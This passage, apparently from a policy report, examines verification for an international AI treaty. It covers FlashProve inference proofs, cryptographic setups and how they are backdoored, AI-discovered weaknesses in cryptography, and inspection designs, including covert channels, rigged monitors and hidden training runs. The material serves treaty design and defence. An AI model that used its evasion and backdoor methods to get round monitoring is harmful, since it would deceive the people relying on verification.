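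*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two phases. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of a specific set of weights. For each request, it then proves that the model with that fingerprint produced the reply. A customer who paid for an expensive model can check that nobody substituted a cheaper one.

Rival states could rely on a cryptographic proof without trusting the hardware that produced it, which attestation does not allow. China could generate the proof on chips that no American had ever examined, and a false proof should still fail verification. Such proofs would suit an agreement like the example Baker and colleagues give, in which states may deploy powerful models widely only after an evaluation of their risks to international security. Evaluators would test the model with a given fingerprint, and the proofs would show that the public was getting the same model.

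China could nevertheless hide a great deal while every proof it supplied was valid:

- It could run a different model for its own military, which would not ask for proofs.
- It could train a model above the threshold in secret, publish that model's fingerprint and prove all its replies honestly. FlashProve covers inference and does not show how the weights came about.
- It could set an approved model to work on forbidden research.
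- It could use the spare capacity of the same chips for something else.

Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to confirm that hardware is serving inference. To do this, regulators would need to know how much of the chips' capacity the proved replies account for. The provider creates each proof after the reply has been generated, and the proof does not show which machine generated it. If the declared replies would take up 60% of a site's capacity, the other 40% remains unexplained.

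Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens a second, and an ordinary processor checked each proof in about 17 seconds. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof of this model's output took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number when it processes requests in batches. Proving a reply still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it.

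At that rate, proving every reply would take an impractical amount of GPU time, but a verifier can ask for proofs of a random sample after the provider has committed to all its replies. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the GPU time. As with containers, 300 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that used the wrong model for 1% of replies, and a single H100 could produce them in under 50 minutes. But the strong guarantee doesn't cover replies outside the sample. If China forged one reply among ten million, 300 proofs would have a 0.003% chance of including it.

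The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far fewer than AI agents read and write in a long task. A treaty would also need a similar proof system for training, which involves further calculations. If proving training took the same multiple of the original computing time, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours and would then need 8 to 11 days to prove it. That would be a heavy burden on a company, but a state might accept it for a few declared runs.

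Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge in Lean. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. That is a large job, because the Lean material is nearly 400 megabytes, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). The same article says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, did most of the complex work. A rival government's experts would not need to read all of the Lean material, because Lean can recheck the proofs. They could concentrate on the definitions, the axioms and the wording of the theorems.

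The program that generates proofs has not been formally verified. This is a greater concern for the prover than for the verifier, because a fault there could leak secrets or make an honest proof fail, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false one. FlashProve includes two programs for checking proofs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. A formal proof in Lean shows that the slow one accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof, but a state trying to cheat would look for an unusual proof on which they differ. For a few hundred sampled replies, the verifier would therefore do better to wait for the slow program.

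## Choosing cryptographic parameters that rivals can trust for decades

Before anyone can produce a proof, somebody has to choose the system's *parameters*, which are a hash function or an elliptic curve (a type of equation behind much of today's cryptography), the key lengths and a few fixed numbers. A government that picked them alone could hide a weakness in them that its rival might never find. Even parameters that both governments chose honestly can become weak during a treaty that lasts decades.

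### The secret left over from a trusted setup

Many short proofs turn a computation into a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a test at one random point almost certainly exposes a false claim, as long as the prover did not know the point beforehand.

Suppose China falsely claims that x² + 1 and 3x − 1 are the same polynomial. At x = 7 the polynomials equal 50 and 20, so the claim fails a test there. They are equal only at x = 1 and x = 2. If China knew in advance that the test would use x = 2, it could make this false claim and pass.

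In a live exchange, the verifier can pick the point after the prover has committed to its polynomials. A *trusted setup* makes the exchange unnecessary. Somebody picks a secret point s once, publishes scrambled versions of s, s², s³ and so on, and deletes s. A prover can evaluate its polynomials at s by doing arithmetic on the scrambled numbers, without learning s. The proofs can be as short as 200 bytes, and a computer can check one in milliseconds.

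Anyone who kept s could prove false statements, and nobody could tell from the proofs. This is because the proofs are zero-knowledge, which cryptographers establish by showing that someone who knew s could make a proof that looks identical to an honest one without any of the secret data.

In a *multi-party ceremony*, no single person knows s. The first participant picks a secret number a and publishes scrambled powers of a. The second picks b and turns these into scrambled powers of a × b. Each later participant multiplies in another secret number, and s is the product of them all. Participants also prove that they built on the previous result, so anyone can check the transcript. Recovering s requires every secret number, so the setup is safe if at least one participant deletes theirs.

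If the United States contributes the number *a* and China contributes *b*, Beijing cannot forge a proof as long as Washington has deleted *a*, even if Beijing kept *b*. The same holds the other way round, so each government has to trust only its own staff and computers. The main danger is theft. If a Chinese agent copied *a*, Beijing could forge proofs without leaving any sign in them. Washington could have several teams contribute from separate buildings and then destroy their computers, so that a thief would need every team's number. A third country that wanted to rely on the proofs could add its own contribution.

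Anyone who keeps s can forge proofs, which harms only the verifier. Washington could therefore create the parameters for Chinese proofs by itself, and China could check before using them that they were well formed and would not leak its data. Fuchsbauer (2018) showed in *Subversion-Zero-Knowledge SNARKs* that a prover can make this check for several standard systems. But the proofs would not convince third parties, because Washington could have forged them.

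### Doing without a setup

The table compares four common designs. The sizes are typical figures and vary with the computation.

| Design | Setup | Proof size | Time to check | Security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 (2016) | A new one for each program | About 200 bytes | Milliseconds | Elliptic curves |
| PLONK (2019) | One for all programs up to a set size | Under 1 kilobyte | Milliseconds | Elliptic curves |
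| Bulletproofs (2017) | None | 1–2 kilobytes | Grows with the computation | Elliptic curves |
| STARKs (2018) | None | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | Milliseconds | A hash function |

With Groth16, the two governments would need another ceremony whenever they changed the program, for example to close a loophole in the definition of training. Blockchain developers accept this because Groth16 proofs are short and users pay for every byte stored. A treaty verifier that samples 300 proofs of 200 kilobytes each receives only 60 megabytes, so shorter proofs would help it little. A hash-based system therefore seems the better default for a treaty, since it needs no ceremony and avoids elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break.

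Systems without a setup still have parameters. A STARK's verifier spot-checks data that the prover has committed to, and the designer decides how many checks are enough. Many designers relied on a conjecture which implied that, in one common configuration, each check would cut a cheater's chance of success to a quarter, so 64 checks would reduce it to 2⁻¹²⁸. In November 2025, Diamond and Gruen, and separately Crites and Stewart, disproved the strongest form of the conjecture. Under the proven bound for that configuration, each check only halves the cheater's chance, so a cautious designer would use 128 checks and accept longer proofs.

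### Who should propose constants and build equipment

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that NIST, the American standards agency, published in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen. From its secret state s, the generator computes s × Q for its output and s × P for its next state. In an August 2007 talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that anyone who had chosen the points so that P = e × Q could multiply an output by e to get the next state. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities. In Shumow and Ferguson's tests, 32 bytes of output were enough to predict everything that followed.

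In September 2013, the New York Times reported that memos leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had created the back door. NIST advised against using the generator that month and dropped it from the standard in 2015. By then someone else had exploited the design. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) showed that an intruder had changed the parameter Q in Juniper's firewalls in 2012, which would have let whoever chose the new value decrypt the traffic.

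If American inspectors used such a generator to choose which chip-hours to recompute, China could predict later choices from earlier ones. So neither side should supply unexplained constants. Instead, the two governments can each commit to a random number, reveal both, and hash them together to produce the constants. If one refuses to reveal its number after seeing the other's, they have to start again, and repeated refusals would be suspicious. Deriving constants from the digits of pi or another innocent-looking source gives weaker protection. *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (Bernstein et al., 2014) demonstrated that a proposer can try many innocent-looking formulas until one gives a weak result.

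Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the Washington Post's *The intelligence coup of the century* revealed, from internal CIA and German histories, that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970. The two agencies rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Soviet Union and China, which distrusted the firm's Western ties, never became customers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign ownership since 1993.

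Buying from a neutral country is therefore not enough. A verifier can and should check cryptographic proofs on a computer it built, running software it wrote. Monitoring devices inside the other country pose a harder problem because both governments have to trust them.

Zcash, a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments, held a setup ceremony with six participants in 2016. On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found a mistake in the 2014 paper that described the proof system. Following the paper, the participants had published some numbers that honest provers did not need. A cheater could use them to bypass a check that tied each proof to its statement, and so create unlimited counterfeit coins. The flaw would have existed even if all six participants had been honest.

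The company told very few people and took down the ceremony transcript, which contained the numbers. It replaced the proof system on 28 October 2018 and disclosed the flaw on 5 February 2019 in *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*. It had seen no sign of counterfeiting but could not rule it out, because the proofs hide the amounts. Users moving coins out of the old system had to reveal how many they were moving, so anyone could check that no more coins left than had entered.

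For a treaty, this is a reason to have experts from both sides recheck the mathematics of a setup as well as its transcript, and to keep some accounting outside the cryptography, such as comparing a site's total declared work with its power use. The discoverer, acting responsibly, kept the flaw from almost everyone for eleven months, and a rival government would have even less reason to disclose such a flaw.

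### How long each guarantee has to last

A proof has to be sound when the verifier checks it, but it has to protect a secret for as long as the secret matters. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Suppose two governments start replacing an algorithm now and finish in four years, and someone breaks it 12 years from now. Proofs checked during those four years were sound, because nobody could forge them at the time. But if an encrypted file sent in the fourth year has to stay secret for ten years, it could be read two years too soon. According to a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organisation has a problem if the years its data must stay secret plus the years it needs to replace the algorithm exceed the years until the algorithm is broken.

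A later break in the hash function can still affect past checks if the verifier uses old records again. Suppose China commits to its chip register in 2027 and opens the commitment in 2040, after someone has broken the hash function. Depending on the kind of break, China might be able to produce a false register with the same fingerprint. To prevent this, the prover can fingerprint every record with two unrelated hash functions from the start. It can also fingerprint its old records again with a new function, as long as it does so before the old one fails.

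What a break reveals about the prover's secrets depends on the kind of zero-knowledge:

| Kind of zero-knowledge | What it hides the data from | What an old proof reveals after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Unlimited computing power | Nothing |
| Statistical | Unlimited computing power, apart from a negligible chance | Almost certainly nothing |
| Computational | A verifier with limited computing power | Possibly the secret data |

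In the map game, the prover answers tails by opening only the roads on its round trip, and the shuffled town names stay hidden. If the commitments hide those names only from today's computers, a verifier that saved the record of a single tails round could one day open the shuffle and read off the real trip.

Commitments can instead hide their contents from any computer, however powerful. A prover with enough computing power could then open one in more than one way, because if a commitment fit only one message, enough computation would reveal that message. Hiding of this kind is usually the right choice for a long treaty. If the cryptography were later broken, a prover could cheat in new proofs unless the two sides changed the algorithm in time, but the data behind old proofs would stay hidden. Groth16 and Bulletproofs already work this way. Hash-based systems rely partly on the hash function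 for hiding, so the prover needs to check how much would stay hidden if that function were broken.

The zero-knowledge property also applies only to the proof, so a hash published alongside it can still reveal a secret. If China published a plain hash of the number of training runs at a site, Washington could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. To prevent this, China would need to add a long random string to the number before hashing it.

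### AI has made algorithms age faster

Cryptographers trust an algorithm when many experts have tried to break it and failed. HAWK, a message-signing scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review at NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but would have needed keys twice as long to reach their intended strength. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme.

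A state could afford thousands of such searches, so two years of human review is now weak evidence that an algorithm is safe. The two governments should also want to know how much AI effort has failed to break it. Anthropic reports that the model sped up attacks on Poseidon, a hash function designed for proof systems, by less than a factor of ten. This is reassuring because it removes only about three bits from a security margin that is often 128 bits.

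Progress in factoring is easier to plan for. RSA, an older system, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. The public record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored* equates this to breaking a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher. Lu's number was only 33 bits longer than the previous record, whereas RSA keys in use normally have at least 2,048 bits. Designers can allow for such progress by choosing longer keys.

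Longer keys may not protect against new mathematical attacks. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but they did not publicly name any algorithm and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai). If he is right, three of the four proof designs in the table above could be affected.

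Confidence in the new standards has also fallen somewhat. The two main standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on *structured lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic announced a quantum attack on problems of this kind. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, which is far beyond what is practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, sees more danger in making a mistake while rushing to change keys. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and nobody yet knows whether improved versions will work against systems in use.

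### What the treaty should specify

The treaty text should not name a particular algorithm, since amending a treaty can take years. It can leave the list of approved algorithms to a technical annex that both governments can change quickly. The equipment also has to be able to adopt new algorithms. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A sealed monitor in a Chinese data centre could easily have this problem. It should accept new algorithms only if both governments have signed the update, so that neither can use an update to install a back door.

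CIRG also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. For example, the verifier can require two proofs of the same statement, one based on a hash function and the other on an elliptic curve. If there is a 5% chance that China secretly knows how to break each scheme, and these chances are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that it can forge both proofs. A pair of lattice schemes would give much less protection, since one discovery might break both.

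Using two proof systems instead of one can put the prover's secrets at greater risk. If each system has a 5% chance of being broken, and breaking either would reveal the data, the chance of exposure rises from 5% to almost 10%. The prover can avoid this by using systems with perfect or statistical zero-knowledge. Encryption is different because a sender can encrypt a message twice, so that an eavesdropper has to break both layers.

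The two governments also need a plan for when an algorithm fails. Even though they are hurrying, Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027. A site with 100,000 H100s can pass the running example's threshold in three hours, so a treaty could not go months without checks. The replacement algorithm should therefore already be installed, and the plan should specify who can suspend an algorithm and what extra inspections will apply in the meantime.

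Commitments matter most in such an emergency. If China keeps committing to its logs with a hash function that still works, it can supply the missing proofs weeks later. If the only hash function has failed, China could rewrite the logs before supplying the proofs. The second fingerprint protects against this and takes little extra computation. China would also have to keep the underlying data long enough to prove recent statements again.

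The two sides can quickly agree that an algorithm has failed if the attack runs in a few hours, because anyone can watch it recover a key. A theoretical attack takes longer to judge. Anthropic says that Claude needed a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The treaty should therefore let either government suspend an algorithm before experts agree on whether an attack works.

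### When one side may know a break

By December 2026, a Chinese negotiator had good reason to suspect that the United States knew of cryptographic weaknesses that China did not. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the AI companies believe they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, although they have not done so. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that the NSA is considering a rule giving it the first look at significant findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI cryptography research at the agency's request. US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, and Chinese researchers could also make the same discoveries themselves.

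A treaty rule requiring each government to disclose any break it finds would be hard to enforce, because a government that kept one secret could always claim not to have known. It would be more practical to let each verifier, as the party a forged proof would deceive, choose from the agreed list which proof systems the other side must use, and change its choice without giving a reason. If Washington learned that China could forge one kind of proof, it could ask for another without revealing what it knew. The NSA did something similar in December when it urged a faster move to new algorithms without describing the weakness. A sudden request would still be a hint, so both governments could change systems on a regular schedule to make an urgent change stand out less.

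This does not help a verifier that does not know its rival has found a break. That verifier has to rely on the second proof and the checks that do not depend on cryptography. If American experts learned in 2030 that China might have been able to forge proofs since 2028, they would have to go back to power records, chip counts and other physical evidence from those two years, so the treaty should require both sides to keep that evidence.

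## Protecting the inspected state from the inspector

Power records, chip counts and other physical evidence come from inspectors and instruments inside the inspected country. An American team that visits a Chinese data centre to look for violations could also be there to spy. The threat model therefore also needs to cover attacks by the verifier.

In the running example, Washington might want secrets, such as model weights or a training method, or targets, such as a cooling plant whose loss would shut down a site. It might also want a pretext for accusing China, so that it could leave the agreement and blame Beijing.

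The United States controls its inspectors and any equipment it supplies. China can search the inspectors and watch them work, but it can't control what American analysts later do with the data. A cautious designer assumes that the inspecting country keeps everything it collects and combines it with satellite images and reports from spies. Because the agreement binds both countries, the United States has the same worries about Chinese inspectors.

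### Why the two needs can rule out a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare mainly because the access that shows a state's compliance can also expose its weaknesses. If no level of access gives the inspector enough assurance while keeping the inspected state safe, the two sides make no deal.

In their model, one state can try to arm in each period, and the other can respond with an attack or an arms race. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the first state complies if

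[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring detects it, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if its attempt fails and monitoring detects it. It also loses the reward if it succeeds, because the model assumes that new weapons become known at once.

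Suppose λ is 10%, k is 1, G is 50 and S is 10. The right side is then 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring must detect at least a third of attempts. If G is 100, it must detect at least 89%. An AI agreement might need a higher detection rate than the formula gives, because a state could keep a finished model secret and still benefit from it.

There is also a ceiling on τ. More access gives the verifier more information that would help it in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point the verifier would gain more by using that information than by keeping the agreement. If the ceiling were 60%, a deal would be possible in the case that needs a τ of 33% but not in the one that needs 89%. A larger gain from cheating also lowers the ceiling, because the prover then needs a better offer to stay in the agreement.

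If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no ceiling on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the verifier would see any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than without a deal.

How much an inspection exposes depends on what else is at the site. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might also have identified targets for bombing. A data centre is a difficult case because, as Daley points out, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

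The secret a state wants to protect may also be a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A state would have a similar reason to refuse a count of its AI chips if it had fewer working chips than its rivals believed.

### The test on Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war and still had the experts to restart it, so satellites and spies could not give Washington enough assurance. But the security service that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and inspecting them could have revealed how he guarded himself at a time when the United States was helping his opponents. Coe and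 Vaynman report that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved palaces or sites linked to the security service. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Iraq's behaviour has other explanations. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based partly on Saddam's recorded meetings, argues that his government did not cooperate fully because it doubted that any amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In the formula, S would then be close to zero, and safer inspections would not have helped. The main evidence comes from August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected and Iraq disclosed what it thought he knew. This suggests that Iraq had been hiding past work for fear of further punishment. The study accepts that fear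 for the regime's security explains more of Iraq's conduct later in the decade, especially after 1998. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its officials.

Iraq is also an unusual test of a theory about bargaining because it accepted inspections after losing a war. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. They note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better-protected inspections would have prevented. The theory is also hard to test because researchers judge how dangerous access was mostly from what officials said while accepting or refusing it.

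### How intelligence agencies used UNSCOM

A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied, but this can fail if the inspectorate depends on other governments. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991, had no intelligence section of its own and relied on governments for experts, photographs and equipment.

From the mid-1990s, UNSCOM's inspectors listened to the Iraqi security service's radios to learn where it was moving weapons material. TIME reported in January 1999 that they at first carried Israeli scanners in backpacks, and that British analysts found 99% of the recordings useless. In March 1998, American military intelligence agents entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic devices that sent the intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency in Maryland.

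American officials confirmed that UNSCOM had asked for this help. But according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy only the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said that information gained through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. Officials conceded to TIME that the recordings could provide details on possible targets but said they had been only moderately useful. The White House denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to help overthrow the regime, as CBS News reported in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

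Another operation apparently had nothing to do with disarmament. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that American technicians hid antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. Without UNSCOM's knowledge, the antennas intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

These reports made UNSCOM much harder to revive, though they did not cause the breakdown, since Iraq had stopped the inspections in August 1998, before they appeared. In February 1999, Butler, already facing criticism in the Security Council, said he would not seek another term. In March, a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. In December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, with France, Russia and China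 abstaining, according to the Washington Institute. Washington, which later went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist, went without inspections for nearly four years, until Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for protecting a site during an inspection that another member has demanded. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present, and it can let the inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of showing every room. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

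These protections take time to arrange, and the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. In that time, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete more than a third of a run of 10²⁴ operations. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules have been tried only in rehearsals.

In a data centre, China could cover the racks that do military work and let the inspectors count the chips in the others. But a cheater would put the forbidden run in the covered racks, so the inspectors would need some other check on those racks, such as measuring how much power they draw.

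### Equipment that answers only yes or no

A sensor can sometimes replace a human inspector who would otherwise see the inspected state's secrets. Coe and Vaynman report that after the United States gave up on searching anywhere and at any time for intermediate-range missiles, it proposed a narrower plan that included a sensor at a Soviet missile factory. The sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

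Nuclear scientists have built prototypes of a similar device, called an *information barrier*, for inspecting warheads. A detector measures the warhead's radiation and sends the result to a computer, which compares it with a fixed standard and turns on a green or red light. The inspector never sees the measurement.

One such answer reveals only one bit, but several together can reveal much more. Suppose a device answers whether a site has more than a certain number of chips, and the verifier can choose the number each time. By halving the range with every question, the verifier could narrow an estimate from between zero and 100,000 chips to a range of about 100 in ten questions. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions, and on how often the verifier may ask them, before the device is used.

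### Why authentication and certification conflict

The verifier needs *authentication*, which is assurance that the device's reports are true, and the host needs *certification*, which is assurance that the device leaks no secrets. Each side wants to examine the device alone but has good reason not to let the other do so.

Suppose American engineers bring a power monitor to a Chinese data centre. China wants to take the monitor apart before switching it on, but could alter it in the process. The United States would then want to take the monitor home after use to check for changes, but by then its memory might hold Chinese secrets. If China supplies the monitor instead, the United States has even more reason to suspect it.

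An information barrier makes authentication harder because it hides the measurements that might reveal a fault. A green light from a rigged device looks the same as a green light from a genuine one. The verifier can test the device on an object that should turn the light red, but an engineer could have rigged it to work correctly only when it receives a hidden signal during tests. Simple devices help both sides because they have fewer parts in which to hide anything.

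### Devices that both sides build

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small security processor to each AI chip to report or restrict what the chip does. The paper considers adapting a commercial design but warns that companies usually plan for weaker attackers and rush their chips to market. If rival states designed the processor together, engineers from each side could demand a reason for every choice, which would make a back door harder to insert.

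States that cannot work together could each build a processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their results differed. This would expose a Chinese processor that reported a false result or an American one that added stolen data to its report. The processors would sit inside two nested enclosures, one from each side. Aarne and Petrie say that a rise in cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, for example, might be acceptable.

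This design gives each side a way to shut down the other's chips, because a processor can force a disagreement whenever its maker wants. Using the design on monitoring equipment would be safer, because a disagreement there would stop the reports but leave the data centre running. Comparing outputs also doesn't stop a processor from leaking data by radio or through its power use, so the enclosures have to block those routes.

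### Using one device and taking the others apart

Random selection eases the conflict between authentication and certification. Suppose China supplies ten identical monitors. The United States picks one at random for the data centre and takes the other nine home to examine. Those nine have never been exposed to secret information, so China can let them leave the country. The monitor in use stays in China, and China can destroy it when the treaty ends.

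If China supplies ten monitors, the United States can choose one at random for use and examine the other nine in its laboratory. If China altered only one, that monitor has a 10% chance of being used. If China altered two or more, at least one goes to the laboratory. China therefore has at most a 10% chance of getting an altered monitor into use undetected, or 1% if it supplies 100. If the United States supplies the monitors, China chooses and examines them instead. If the two countries build the monitors together, each should examine some, and both should contribute to the random choice.

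These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every alteration. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can change how a chip behaves without changing its visible layout, by altering the chemical treatment of its transistors. If China altered all ten monitors in ways the laboratory could not detect, random selection would give no protection. Both sides also need seals and cameras to protect the chosen monitor after installation.

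Aarne and Petrie apply the same idea to mass production. They suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices and taking detailed images of at least some of the chips. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the attacker had altered only one, the chance would be 0.1%. A secret training run needs many altered chips, but one may be enough to steal a model, so the sampling protects the verifier much better than the prover. Assigning devices to customers at random helps the prover, because a spy who has altered one device then cannot choose where it goes.

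### Limiting what can leave

The host can also assume that some equipment is leaking and limit how fast data can get out. Suppose the verifier's computer works in a sealed room at the data centre, and shielding holds any hidden transmission to 1 kilobit per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 × 10¹² bits and would take about 250 years to leak at that rate. The limit gives much less protection to small secrets, since a short description of a new training method could leak in seconds.

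| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at one bit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 8 × 10¹² | 250 years | 22 billion years |
| Small model with a billion parameters, 4 bits each | 4 × 10⁹ | 46 days | 11 million years |
| 500-byte description of a training method | 4,000 | 4 seconds | 11 years |
| Encryption key | 256 | A quarter of a second | 256 days |
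| Which of 1,000 missile silos is occupied | 10 | A hundredth of a second | 10 days |

The data limit has to cover the whole site, because 1,000 devices that each leaked a different part of the largest model would leak all of it in three months. A data limit also doesn't stop a person from remembering a training method, so the room should run without staff while it holds secrets.

In the 1970s, American planners considered moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. Soviet sensors would have reported how many silos were occupied without revealing which ones. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the code proving a report was genuine could carry a hidden message. If a sensor can choose among 1,024 valid codes for the same report, its choice conveys ten bits, enough to identify one silo. A scheme that allows only one valid code for each report prevents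 this. The sensor should also report at fixed times so that it cannot signal through its timing.

If the verifier received only one yes-or-no answer a day, even the training method would take about 11 years to leak in the worst case. But the verifier could learn of a violation up to a day late, and by then a large site could already have passed the threshold. Hourly answers would shorten the delay, but the training method could then leak in about five and a half months.

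### Protection against fabricated evidence

None of these limits stops a verifier from making a false accusation, because that does not require taking anything out of the inspected site. The verifier could alter a power record in Washington and publish it as proof of a secret training run.

To prevent this, the monitoring equipment can sign each record immediately and give both governments a copy. If only the United States or only China holds the signing key, that government can forge records. Each record should therefore carry two signatures, one from a device the United States controls and one from a device China controls, so that neither government can produce a false record by itself. Either could still stop the records by refusing to sign, so the treaty needs to specify a response, such as a joint visit within hours.

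Physical evidence needs similar protection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can keep part of any sample that inspectors take and have it analysed if the inspectorate's laboratories report a banned substance. The inspectorate sends its samples to more than one laboratory, along with blank samples that should test negative. For a disputed computer file, each side could keep a sealed copy, and laboratories in several other countries could repeat the analysis. Using several makes it less likely that a laboratory secretly working for either side, as the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG did for the CIA, could decide the result.

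These measures show that nobody altered the evidence after it was collected, but not that it was genuine to begin with. If an inspector, perhaps one planted by an intelligence agency, brought a banned chip into the building, both governments could sign an accurate record of finding it there. The host therefore needs to search inspectors on arrival and film the inspection.

### Does better analysis help or hurt?

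Daley argues that better AI analysis will make monitoring both more effective and more dangerous to the inspected state. A system that can find a hidden training run in records of chip use can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. It can combine the records with satellite images, hiring data and publications, and it can reanalyze them years later with better methods. Better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder, because the inspected state offers less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the verifier to ask for more access.

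Better analysis reduces both the records a verifier needs and the records a prover can safely hand over, and it prevents a deal if the

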